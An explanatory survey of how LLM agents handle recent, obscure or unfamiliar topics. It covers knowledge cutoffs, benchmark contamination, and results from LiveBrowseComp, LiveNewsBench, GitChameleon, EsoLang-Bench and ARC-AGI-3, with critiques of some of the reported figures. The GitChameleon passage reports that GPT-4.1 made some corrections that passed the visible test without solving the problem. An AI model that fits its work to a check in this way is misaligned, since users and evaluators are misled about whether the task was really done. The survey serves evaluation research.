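# How agent systems perform on new topics, and how detecting novelty can tighten evidence and review requirements

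## What makes a topic new to an agent system

An agent system is a language model that takes several steps with tools, such as web search or running code, to complete a task. People give these systems questions that would take hours of reading, and get back a report with citations. How far they can trust the report depends partly on the topic. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) argues that agent systems are most reliable on work that resembles their training data. A topic can differ from that data by being recent, by being obscure, or by calling for a method that nobody has written down. A novelty detector is any rule or model that sorts topics into familiar and new, so that the system can apply stricter requirements to the new ones, such as more evidence or a check by an expert.

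*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system as a language model and a harness, which is ordinary computer code that writes the prompts, calls the tools and keeps the loop running. The content of an answer comes partly from the model and partly from documents that the tools retrieve, and a new topic can make either source less reliable.

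### What a model holds in its weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next word. The weights retain some of the facts in that text, which the model can then state in response to a suitable question. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020), an early account, treats the trained model as a kind of database that people can query in everyday language. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. Testers measure it with closed-book questions, which the model has to answer without search tools.

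A model is only partly like a database. Whether it retains a claim depends on how often the training text repeats the claim, not on whether the claim is true, as *Caveat Lector* (2024) explains to lawyers who use these systems. A model can therefore learn a popular mistake well but retain nothing usable about a village that only two web pages mention. Recall also depends on the form of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that facts a model had learned for one kind of task often failed to appear in another, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing. Models can also recall an outdated fact instead of a newer one they have stored. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents models that name the former holder of an office even though the successor's name is also in the weights. Putting a date in front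 of the question often brings out the successor's name.

### The knowledge cutoff

Developers seldom retrain a model after releasing it. Retraining is expensive, and training on new data can make the model lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Each model therefore has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, for instance, gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 and lists web search as a separate tool. Information about later events has to come from search or the user.

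A model's knowledge thins out before its training data ends, which a single cutoff date doesn't show. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on public information through July 2025, but its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for months, so any training set has the least text about the latest events it covers.

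The date a model's knowledge ends can also differ from one body of text to another. *Dated Data* (2024) gives the example of a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model that has an advertised cutoff of 2023 but reproduces a 2022 version of the tax code. Web crawls contain much outdated material, and the filters meant to remove duplicate pages miss some old copies.

A model's own report of its training cutoff is unreliable. When Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked xAI's Grok-4 for its cutoff in *LLMLagBench*, it answered November 2023, but xAI declared November 2024 and the model's answers to questions about the news pointed to late 2024. An event's date also doesn't show whether a particular model can recall it. *FutureBench* (2026) therefore first asks every model every question without supporting text, and counts a fact as known to a model only if that model answers correctly.

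### Retrieval and synthesis

Retrieval means fetching documents for the model to read before it answers. Basic retrieval follows a fixed sequence. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries, collects passages, reorders them by relevance, and gives the model the best few together with the question. The model then writes an answer and cites the passages. An agent system runs the search itself. It can rephrase the query if the first results are poor, open a page, follow a lead and search again.

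Synthesis is the step that turns the collected sources into a report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) writes the whole process down compactly. An agent receives a question q and has three actions: search the web, fetch a page, stop. It uses them to build a pool of evidence D, and then produces a report

r = f_θ(q, D)

where θ stands for the weights of the model. A good report has to satisfy three conditions at once: the evidence supports its claims, it handles the sources consistently with one another, and it covers what the user asked for.

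Even with retrieval, the model's weights (θ in that formula) still determine what it searches for, which results it treats as relevant, and what it writes where the evidence runs out. A model that did not learn a new term in training may search for a similar older one. According to Feng and Liu, when a poor document gets into the retrieved pool, the agent has no principled way to discount it and uses an irrelevant or outdated page as if it supported the claim. This error is harder to spot than an invented citation because the cited source exists.

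### Three kinds of novelty

A topic is *new to the model* when it is absent from the training data or rare in it, however old the topic is. For example, a fourteenth-century village is as new to the model as something that happened this morning if its history is recorded only in a county archive and a few local books that were not in the training data.

A topic is *thinly documented* when few independent, reliable sources have covered it. Suppose a phone goes on sale on Friday, and on Saturday one buyer posts that the battery overheats. By Sunday, six websites have repeated the claim. A search now returns seven pages, but the only source is the buyer's post, and nobody has tested the battery.

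A *new kind of task* requires a procedure that has no close example in the training data. For example, a teacher invents a quiz on European capitals in which the lowest score wins and pupils may give each other points. Every fact in the quiz is familiar and the rules fit on half a page, but the training data contains no example of someone playing it well.

People use the word "new" for all of these conditions because they often occur together. They can also occur separately, as in the following cases for a model whose cutoff was a few months ago.

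| Topic | New to the model | Thinly documented | New kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old, obscure village with good local histories | yes | no | no |
| A famous event of last week | yes | no | no |
| The phone battery, two days after the first post | yes | yes | no |
| A much-copied medieval anecdote that rests on one chronicle | no | yes | no |
| The teacher's quiz on capitals | no | no | yes |

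Famous recent events mislead most often, because an event can be missing from a model's training data and still be well documented. Within hours there may be official statements, eyewitness reports and coverage from dozens of newsrooms, so an agent that searches competently can write a sound account. The reverse is true of a widely copied anecdote, which the model can recite fluently even though all the copies go back to one writer. That fluency is a poor guide to how well supported the anecdote is.

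Each kind produces a different kind of error. When a topic is new to the model, the missing knowledge is seldom visible in the answer, because the model substitutes the closest older equivalent. Pęzik and colleagues give an example from occupational health. They asked Llama 3.1, which has a likely cutoff of October 2023, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The answer relied on older, less protective American thresholds. It omitted the limit that the European Union had set at exactly that level in February 2024, and gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

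When little has been written about a topic, the sources an agent finds are more likely to be unreliable. First reports are often wrong and later pages repeat them, so an agent that counts pages will mistake the repetition for confirmation. Search engines also rank some page first even when no good page exists, and researchers call such a query a data void.

On a new kind of task, an agent typically errs by applying a familiar procedure that does not fit. In the teacher's quiz, that procedure is collecting as many points as possible. Feng and Liu see the same habit in research work, where an agent asked to explain an unexpected result turns to common explanations and may miss the unusual one that is correct. Searching further helps less here than in the village example, because the agent lacks a method, which may not be in any document.

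Engineers use the broader term "distribution shift" for a difference between the cases a system was trained or tuned on and the cases it now receives. All three kinds of novelty can cause it, and so can changes that have little to do with novelty, such as users starting to write in another language. The term is mostly relevant to settings tuned on one set of questions and then used on another.

### Why a fixed benchmark can hide the gap

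A benchmark is a set of test questions with known answers that developers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks keep the same questions for years, which is convenient but makes them bad at measuring performance on new topics.

One cause is benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: web crawlers copy the file with the questions, blog posts and teaching materials discuss the solutions, collections of practice questions for fine-tuning include similar items, and developers occasionally add the benchmark on purpose to raise a score. Removing exact matches leaves paraphrases and translations in place. Restricting access only slows contamination, according to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), because the material can still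 arrive indirectly, for example through text that another model generated. Contamination is therefore likely even when developers act in good faith, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes.

Even if a question has never leaked, the facts behind it may be in a model's training data. Suppose someone writes a question in 2024 about an event of that year and never publishes it. For a model with a 2023 training cutoff, the question tests whether the system can find and read sources. A model with a 2026 cutoff has been trained on two years of writing about the event and can answer from memory, so the newer system looks better at searching than it is. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, therefore drops a question for models whose cutoff falls after the question's starting date and keeps it for the others.

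An easy partial check is to run the model closed-book, without tools, because questions it answers correctly this way are poor tests of its ability to search. Another approach is to ask only about very recent facts. The LiveBrowseComp benchmark does this with facts less than 90 days old, and search agents do worse on them.

### What a system can do about a new topic

When a novelty detector marks a topic as new, the system can respond in four ways, which can be combined. It can require more sources and require that they be independent of one another. It can raise its answering threshold, the confidence score below which it withholds an answer or passes it on. It can send the draft to an expert. It can also publish the answer with a plain statement of what remains uncertain.

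Extra searching takes time and money, and for the phone battery there may be no second source to find. Expert review is slow and experts are scarce. Feng and Liu point out that reviewing someone else's 200-line script can take more focused effort than writing one. A statement of uncertainty takes almost no effort to add, but it only helps readers who act on it.

The cost of a higher threshold is easiest to see in numbers. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers itself. Abstention is declining to answer because the system lacks grounds for an answer. Imagine a system that receives 100 questions and attaches a confidence score to each draft answer:

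| Answering threshold | Answers given (coverage) | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 (80%) | 68 | 12 | 20 |
| 90% | 50 (50%) | 47 | 3 | 50 |

The higher threshold removes nine of the twelve wrong answers and raises the share of given answers that are correct from 85% to 94%, but it also withholds 21 correct answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on who handles the withheld questions. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade, so some developers report right, wrong and declined answers separately. Anthropic (2026) does so for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which got more closed-book questions right than its predecessor but also gave slightly more wrong answers.

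A confidence threshold is only as reliable as the scores it is applied to. Scores are calibrated when they match the actual rate of correct answers, so of 20 answers scored at 90%, about 18 should be correct. Suppose a developer tests familiar questions, finds that 18 of 20 such answers are correct, and sets the threshold at 90%. If the topics then change and only 12 of the next 20 answers with that score are correct, the same threshold lets through eight errors instead of two, and the developer can't detect the change from the scores alone.

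## Search agents on facts less than 90 days old

BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions that take a lot of browsing to answer. One asks for the name of a place of learning, giving clues that include a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. Developers quote BrowseComp scores as evidence that their agents search well. But because the clues are old, a model may have learned enough of them in training to guess the answer and use the web only to check it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), by researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, measures how much agents do this and introduces a benchmark of the same name that depends on recent facts.

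### How much agents rely on memory

The researchers first tested six models without search tools on four difficult benchmarks: BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA, and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model had four attempts at each question and received credit if any of them was right (pass@4). The average closed-book score across all models and benchmarks was 38.9%.

On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 had the best closed-book score, 44.5%, and search tools added 28.5 points, bringing it to 73.0%. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved only 20.4% without tools but gained 49.4 points with them, reaching 69.8%. The final scores are about three points apart, although far more of MiniMax M2.5's score comes from memory.

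These closed-book figures are generous because the prompt told the models to make their best guess when uncertain, and pass@4 gives them four guesses. The comparison between models is uneven because the researchers turned off DeepSeek's extended reasoning for this test but let the GLM and Kimi models reason at length.

The next experiment needed documents that the researchers could edit, so they used the collection that Chen, Ma and colleagues assembled in *BrowseComp-Plus* to make comparisons between search agents fairer. It has 830 BrowseComp questions and 100,195 documents, according to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026). Labels show which documents support the answer to each question, which are irrelevant, and which look relevant but don't help. The researchers deleted only the supporting documents from the search index, so agents could still search as usual but would find nothing that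 supported the right answer.

| Model | No tools (pass@4) | Search with supporting documents removed (pass@4) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with this degraded search than with no search. *LiveBrowseComp* argues that a robust agent would ignore unhelpful results and keep a plausible answer, but these agents abandoned correct answers and followed misleading pages.

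Part of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2% may be due to the difference in prompts. The closed-book prompt requires a guess, while the standard prompt for the search agents calls for rigorous investigation and cross-checking. An agent that finds no support and declines to answer gets the same mark as one that names the wrong school. Declining is often the right response when the evidence is missing, so the fall may reflect both a fault and behaviour that a careful user would want.

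The researchers also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than a page it had retrieved, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search returned a supporting document, the agents used it only 24.7% (GLM 5.1) to 32.2% (DeepSeek V3.2) of the time. A document counted as used if its evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within three rounds. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* lists the same error as "observation neglect".

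The neglected evidence is more worrying than the searches based on agents' own guesses, even though the three-round limit misses anything an agent used later. Searching from guesses can be sensible, since a person trying to identify the school would probably also think of candidates and look them up one by one.

### Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes these results to Intrinsic Knowledge Dependence, its term for agents guessing an answer from parametric knowledge and using retrieval mainly to confirm it. The guess is often right on old questions, and a quick search then supplies sources. On a new topic, the model has no good guess to direct its search. Agents can depend on memory this way without benchmark contamination, so filters that look for copies of the test questions can't detect the problem.

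### Writing questions about recent facts

To keep agents from answering from memory, the researchers collected events from six continuously updated databases covering world news (GDELT), films (TMDB), video games (RAWG), software vulnerabilities (CVE/NVD), sports matches (SportsDB) and earthquakes (the US Geological Survey). They discarded any event if information more than 90 days old was enough to establish its core facts. They also removed answers that might change, such as a film's running box-office total.

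Another filter was meant to exclude famous events, because developers may add them to a model soon after they happen. For news, a language model rated each article's geographic audience, the fame of the people or organisations in it, and its effect on society. The filters reduced 459,000 articles to about 1,000. The researchers favoured films with low popularity, few votes and no box-office revenue.

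Trained annotators then wrote the questions. Before starting, each annotator had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions to understand the intended difficulty. Each question had to take several steps to answer, contain at least one clue from the past 90 days, and have one short answer that did not appear in the first three pages of search results.

One annotator started from an eight-minute film released in Britain on 2 March 2026. The question asks for the title of an art film about diaspora, made by two production companies. One company takes its name from a budgeting method of the 1970s in which every cycle starts from zero, and the other has a five-letter name. The director is also the lead actor. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*

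The answer itself need not be recent. Another question describes a software flaw disclosed in 2026, then asks for the year of a similar flaw in an email marketing tool, and the answer is 2020. The recent fact is only one step, but a solver needs it to reach the answer.

Three people checked each question's evidence, and four language models searched for rival answers so that the checkers could reject questions with more than one solution. Three other people tried to solve each question using web search. If any of them succeeded within 30 minutes, the researchers dropped the question as too easy. Checkers also removed a question if they found older pages that could replace all of its recent ones. After these checks, 335 questions remained.

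### Results for eleven models

Without tools, every model scored below 2% on the new questions. The researchers then gave all eleven models the same harness, with web search, a page reader and a Python interpreter. The scores below are averages over four attempts, which is a stricter measure than pass@4. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop (points) |
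|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
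| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

All eleven models scored lower, by an average of 28.6 points. *LiveBrowseComp* reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, and The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* repeats that range. However, the scores in the table show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, with both DeepSeek models dropping by less than 25.

On BrowseComp, the agents answered a noticeable group of questions in very few search rounds, as one would expect if they already suspected the answers. On LiveBrowseComp, that group largely disappeared and searches took more rounds.

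Scores for single subjects are less reliable. In sports, Kimi K2.5 scored 66.7%, while its successor, Kimi K2.6, scored only 33.3%. A gap that large between two versions of one model suggests the category contains few questions.

### The comparison with human searchers

Agents could score lower on new questions because those questions are harder. To check this, the researchers asked a separate group of people to solve questions from both benchmarks with web search, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. The group solved 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of LiveBrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time.

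The argument about memory depends on this result. People can't recall thousands of obscure facts as a model can, so their success rate indicates how hard the searching itself is. If searching is equally hard on both benchmarks, agents must do worse because of something that doesn't affect people. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the agents can no longer rely on remembered facts.

Much of the argument depends on the human test, which is weak evidence because the paper's description of it omits the number of solvers and questions. If people had tried 100 questions from each benchmark, for example, chance could easily have hidden a real difference of about ten points.

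People and agents also have different access to the web. A person can browse a film database directly, while the agents received at most ten results per search from one provider, serper.dev, and read pages through a tool that extracts and summarises the text. If that provider's index lacks recent pages, or the tool extracts or summarises them badly, the agents lose points for reasons unrelated to memory. *LiveBrowseComp* lists the single provider as a limitation. The choice of provider does matter for recent facts. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) compared search providers on 500 time-sensitive questions, and all five models did best with their own built-in search.

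The agents' scores on LiveBrowseComp were low, but not unusually poor compared with people's. On BrowseComp, every agent scored far above the human rate of 30%. On LiveBrowseComp, the agents lost most of that advantage, but eight of the eleven still scored above the human rate of 31%, some only narrowly.

### Other explanations for the drop

LiveBrowseComp's filters select facts that are both recent and obscure, so its results apply to facts with both properties. An old but obscure fact might give agents just as much trouble. Separating the effects of recency and obscurity would require equally obscure questions about facts that are several years old, which LiveBrowseComp doesn't include.

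The obscurity filter is also inconsistent. It gives films and games points for receiving little attention, but it gives the most points to the most severe software flaws. Sports events get points for being a final or for attendance above 50,000, and earthquakes get them for a magnitude of 7 or more. Those criteria favour prominent events, so the benchmark probably mixes obscure facts with some that received wide coverage.

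If memory explains the drop, models that relied on it most should lose the most, and *LiveBrowseComp* reports that the results fit this pattern. The six models with closed-book scores from the removed-evidence experiment only weakly support this. MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of that experiment's questions from memory and dropped 32.4 points on the new benchmark. Kimi K2.5 answered 19.7% and dropped almost as much, 30.1 points. GLM 5.1 answered 23.3% and dropped more than either, 34.1 points. The memory explanation could still hold if partial knowledge helps an agent choose good searches for questions it can't answer from memory. That is plausible, but a closed-book test doesn't measure it.

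The harness may also have contributed to the drop. The researchers limited the text a model could read at once to 256,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Many commercial agents summarise or discard earlier results when they approach their limit, then continue searching. The researchers left out this technique, called context management, to keep the comparison between models fair, so agents that reached the limit had to answer with whatever they had found. The comparison between benchmarks may not be fair, however, because LiveBrowseComp requires longer searches, which are more likely to reach the limit.

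The harness can make a large difference to scores. Steel.dev's leaderboard of BrowseComp results, most of which come from developers, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 83.4% and GPT-5.4 at 82.7%. These are 10 to 22 points above the models' scores in the shared harness. Still, the lower scores are believable for a simple harness. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) ran a basic search loop on 200 BrowseComp questions and measured 64.0% for GLM 5.1 and 61.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, close to the 68.0% and 61.4% in *LiveBrowseComp*.

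Seed 2.0 is an exception. Its BrowseComp score in the table, 77.3%, is the same figure its developer, ByteDance, published for Seed 2.0 Pro. This may be a coincidence, but if the researchers copied the number instead of measuring it, the largest drop in the table compares results from two different set-ups.

*LiveBrowseComp* also claims that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. Its evidence is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation is 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. A correlation of 0.74 still indicates broadly similar orders, and recalculating it from the table gives 0.77.

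DeepSeek V3.2 accounts for most of the difference, ranking last of eleven models on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the correlation between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp is 0.92, higher than the 0.86 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version for the same ten models. On this evidence, BrowseComp is still a fair guide to which agents handle recent, obscure facts better, although it overstates how well they handle them.

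### Agents on major news events

*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) also tests agents on recent facts, but uses prominent events. The researchers take events from Wikipedia's current events archive and collect articles about each one from a list of about 100 news outlets. GPT-5.1 then writes a question that requires information from several of the articles. One question asks how many payloads two lunar landers carried on a SpaceX launch in January 2025 (the answer is 16). A question can enter the benchmark only if GPT-5.1 reaches the same answer again from the articles. One of the researchers also checked the 200 questions in the main test set, which cover events from November and December 2025.

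In the standard test, a model may make up to five searches and open up to five pages. Scores ranged from 11.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, to 84.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 with extended reasoning. The search system also affected scores greatly. GPT-5.2 scored 74.0% in the shared harness and 90.0% with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 40.0% with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues could not control how much either service searched, and they only guess at the causes.

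More searches usually helped. DeepSeek V3.2 without extended reasoning rose from 20.0% with one search to 79.0% with three and 84.5% with seven. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, which is true when comparing one search with seven, but some scores fell as searches were added. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82.0% with five searches to 67.0% with seven, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 70.0% with three to 60.5% with five.

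Some low scores have little to do with new topics. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 48.0%, but it wrote its tool commands in the wrong format in 44% of cases, so its score partly reflects how well it follows instructions. Some models also broke the format when they were allowed only one search, which exaggerates the benefit of allowing more searches.

DeepSeek V3.2 scored 84.5% on LiveNewsBench but only 37.6% on LiveBrowseComp, which also tests recent facts. An agent can evidently do well on events after its training if many newsrooms covered them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) supports this, reporting scores of 89 to 97% for search-enabled commercial chatbots on emerging news. But better coverage can't explain the whole gap between the benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.2 needed only about three searches per LiveNewsBench question, which suggests that the questions are much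 easier, and Zhang and colleagues ran no human comparison like the one for LiveBrowseComp.

Prominence also makes guessing easier. Without internet access, models correctly answered 3.5 to 21.5% of the LiveNewsBench questions, compared with less than 2% on LiveBrowseComp. When asked which American agency struck a dock in Venezuela in September 2025, for example, several models correctly named the CIA, apparently because of its long history of covert operations abroad. A model can therefore guess correctly about an event that isn't in its training data.

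### Newer models

BrowseComp scores have continued to rise. Steel.dev lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2% when four copies work in parallel, GPT-6 Astra at 91.5%, Kimi K3 at 91.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. None of these models was among the eleven tested on LiveBrowseComp or those that Zhang and colleagues tested, so their high scores could reflect better searching, more remembered facts or both. Developers still rely on the older benchmark. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses BrowseComp to compare the search ability of its model, which scored 76.8%, with that of Kimi K3 and others.

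Running the newer models on the existing LiveBrowseComp questions would only partly settle the matter. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff falls almost two months after the short film in the example question was released, so the model may already know the answer. A fair test would need another closed-book check and replacements for any questions a model can now answer from memory. New LiveBrowseComp questions are expensive because people write and check each one. LiveNewsBench automates most of that work at an estimated $700 per release, and Zhang and colleagues plan to update it every three months.

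## New software libraries and unfamiliar games

An agent that writes a program can run it and read the error message, and an agent that plays a game sees the effect of each move. A search agent that gives a wrong answer, such as the wrong film, gets no comparable signal. Results on code and games therefore indicate how much quick feedback can make up for unfamiliarity.

### Contest problems before and after a cutoff

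A common way to test models on new programming problems is to sort the problems by date. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems from contests that three websites held between May 2023 and May 2024. They recorded the date of each contest, so anyone can score a model separately on problems published before and after its knowledge cutoff. If a developer hasn't published a cutoff, they use the model's release date instead. Each problem has about 17 tests, and a program must pass all of them to count as correct.

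Scores on problems from LeetCode, one of the websites, fell sharply after August 2023 for a DeepSeek model, after October 2023 for GPT-4o and after January 2024 for Codestral. Jain and colleagues conclude that the models had probably trained on the older problems. Harder problems are a less likely cause, since they would have lowered every model's score in the same month. The monthly scores are rough, however, because the 235 LeetCode problems average fewer than 20 a month.

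A new contest problem is also fairly familiar. It uses a common programming language and usually a well-known algorithm, so the method is better at exposing remembered solutions than at measuring how a model handles something strange. The method also needs a steady supply of new problems. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, still uses a release of LiveCodeBench whose 1,055 problems end in April 2025. GPT-6 Astra's cutoff is a year later, so none of those problems are new to it.

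### Changes between library versions

A software library is a package of ready-made functions that programmers call from their own code. Its developers sometimes rename or remove a function, and programs written for the old version then fail. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems about such changes in 26 libraries. Each problem specifies the library version the program has to work with. In one, the program has to draw a chart using version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o mini used an outdated setting, `bw`, where that version requires `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, and its program failed the test.

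The strongest models tested, all from early 2025 or before, solved 48 to 51% of the problems in GitChameleon 2.0 on their first attempt. The models had learned several versions of the same library and confused them, as they do with former and current office-holders. Lack of exposure is not the main reason for the low scores, because the library versions date from 2014 to 2023 and Misra and colleagues deliberately chose ones that most of the models had seen in training. GitChameleon 2.0 doesn't test models on libraries released after their training cutoff, which would be new to them.

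The researchers also gave each model the error message from a short visible test and let it correct the programs that had failed. A larger set of hidden tests determined the score.

| Model | Hidden tests, first attempt | Hidden tests, after feedback | Visible test, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% | 76.8% |
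| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.2% | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.8% | 67.7% | 74.4% |

Misra and colleagues' detailed results for 17 models show gains of 11 to 34 points on hidden tests, though they describe the improvement as roughly 10 to 20 points. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, overtook GPT-4.1. Asking models to reason step by step without an error message was much less reliable, and it lowered the score of OpenAI's o1 from 51.2% to 41.2%.

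The last two columns of the table show a limit of this remedy. Before feedback, GPT-4.1 did about equally well on visible and hidden tests (49.1% and 48.5%). After feedback, it scored 13 points higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, so some of its corrections passed the visible test without solving the problem.

### A slow library that raised no error

A program can also run without errors but be a poor choice. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 tasks from research on language models, such as filtering training data or designing a reward function. On its scale, a simple baseline scores about 0 and a solution based on the original research about 80. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 24.0, GPT-5 12.0, GLM-4.5 11.9 and Kimi K2 5.4.

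One agent had to run a language model on a large amount of data within a time limit. It kept using the Transformers library, although another library, vLLM, is more efficient for that job. Wu and colleagues first blame the time limit, which gave the agent no direct signal that its choice was wasteful. They add that the training data may have contained too little about vLLM because the library is relatively new.

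This second explanation is the researchers' untested conjecture, and their own case studies complicate it. In other runs, agents tried vLLM and failed to get correct output from it, so they knew the library existed. They may still have known too little to use it well, but a missing feedback signal would explain the slow choice just as easily.

### Rare programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five deliberately strange programming languages to find tasks with few examples in the training data. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Befunge-98 programs run across a two-dimensional grid, and Whitespace consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions, and Shakespeare programs read like the dialogue of a play. In May 2026, GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare.

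The benchmark has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. Every prompt included the full documentation of the language. In Python or JavaScript, the best models solved all 80 problems. In the rare languages, the best score was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved any problem above the easiest level.

The type of error varied with how rare the language was. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote programs that the interpreter (the software that runs them) could read, but many of the programs did the wrong thing. In the three rarer languages, 70 to 100% of its attempts failed before the program started. For example, its Whitespace programs often contained visible characters, which that language doesn't allow.

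These languages are awkward to write as well as rare, and both contribute to the low scores. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, so even someone who knows the language needs patience to sort a list. Testing a rare language with ordinary grammar would better separate the two causes. Sharma and Chopra cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues on languages derived from Python. In one of these, Pyth, worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra report that three worked examples added an average of 0.8 points in the five stranger languages, but recalculating from their results table gives only about 0.3.

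*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra), a follow-up from June 2026, tested six coding agents on problems from the same benchmark in four of the languages (all but Unlambda). The agents had much better tools this time. They could edit files, run programs locally and keep their work between steps, and they were scored on hidden tests. The strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often avoided writing Brainfuck or Befunge-98 directly. Instead, they wrote a Python program that generated the code, ran the result, and corrected the Python when something went wrong.

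All six agents score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to existing software, according to *The Metaprogramming Reflex*, a blog post about the follow-up (Vaughan, 2026). On the rare languages, however, another post by Vaughan (2026) reports a gap of 88.4 points between the best and worst agents, so the best must have scored at least 88.4% and the worst at most 11.6%. With suitable tools, a strong agent can apparently overcome most of the difficulty of languages that looked nearly impossible a few months earlier, though the weakest agent gained little from access to the same tools.

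### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of two-dimensional puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026. It comes close to a pure test of how agents handle a new kind of task. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, an agent receives no instructions or description of the goal. After each action, it gets a text version of the screen and the number of the current level. The agent has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win.

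The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game, though a typical person may not solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the median among people who completed the level. This is a fairly demanding standard because it leaves out people who gave up.

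Frontier models could barely play the games at first. The scores below all come from runs with the foundation's Standard harness on games it doesn't publish in full.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March (as rescored in April) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported the May figure after a study of 160 replays. Claude Opus 4.7 scored even lower, at 0.18%. The July record may understate what Claude Opus 5 could do, because ARC Prize had time to test only one of the model's reasoning settings, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

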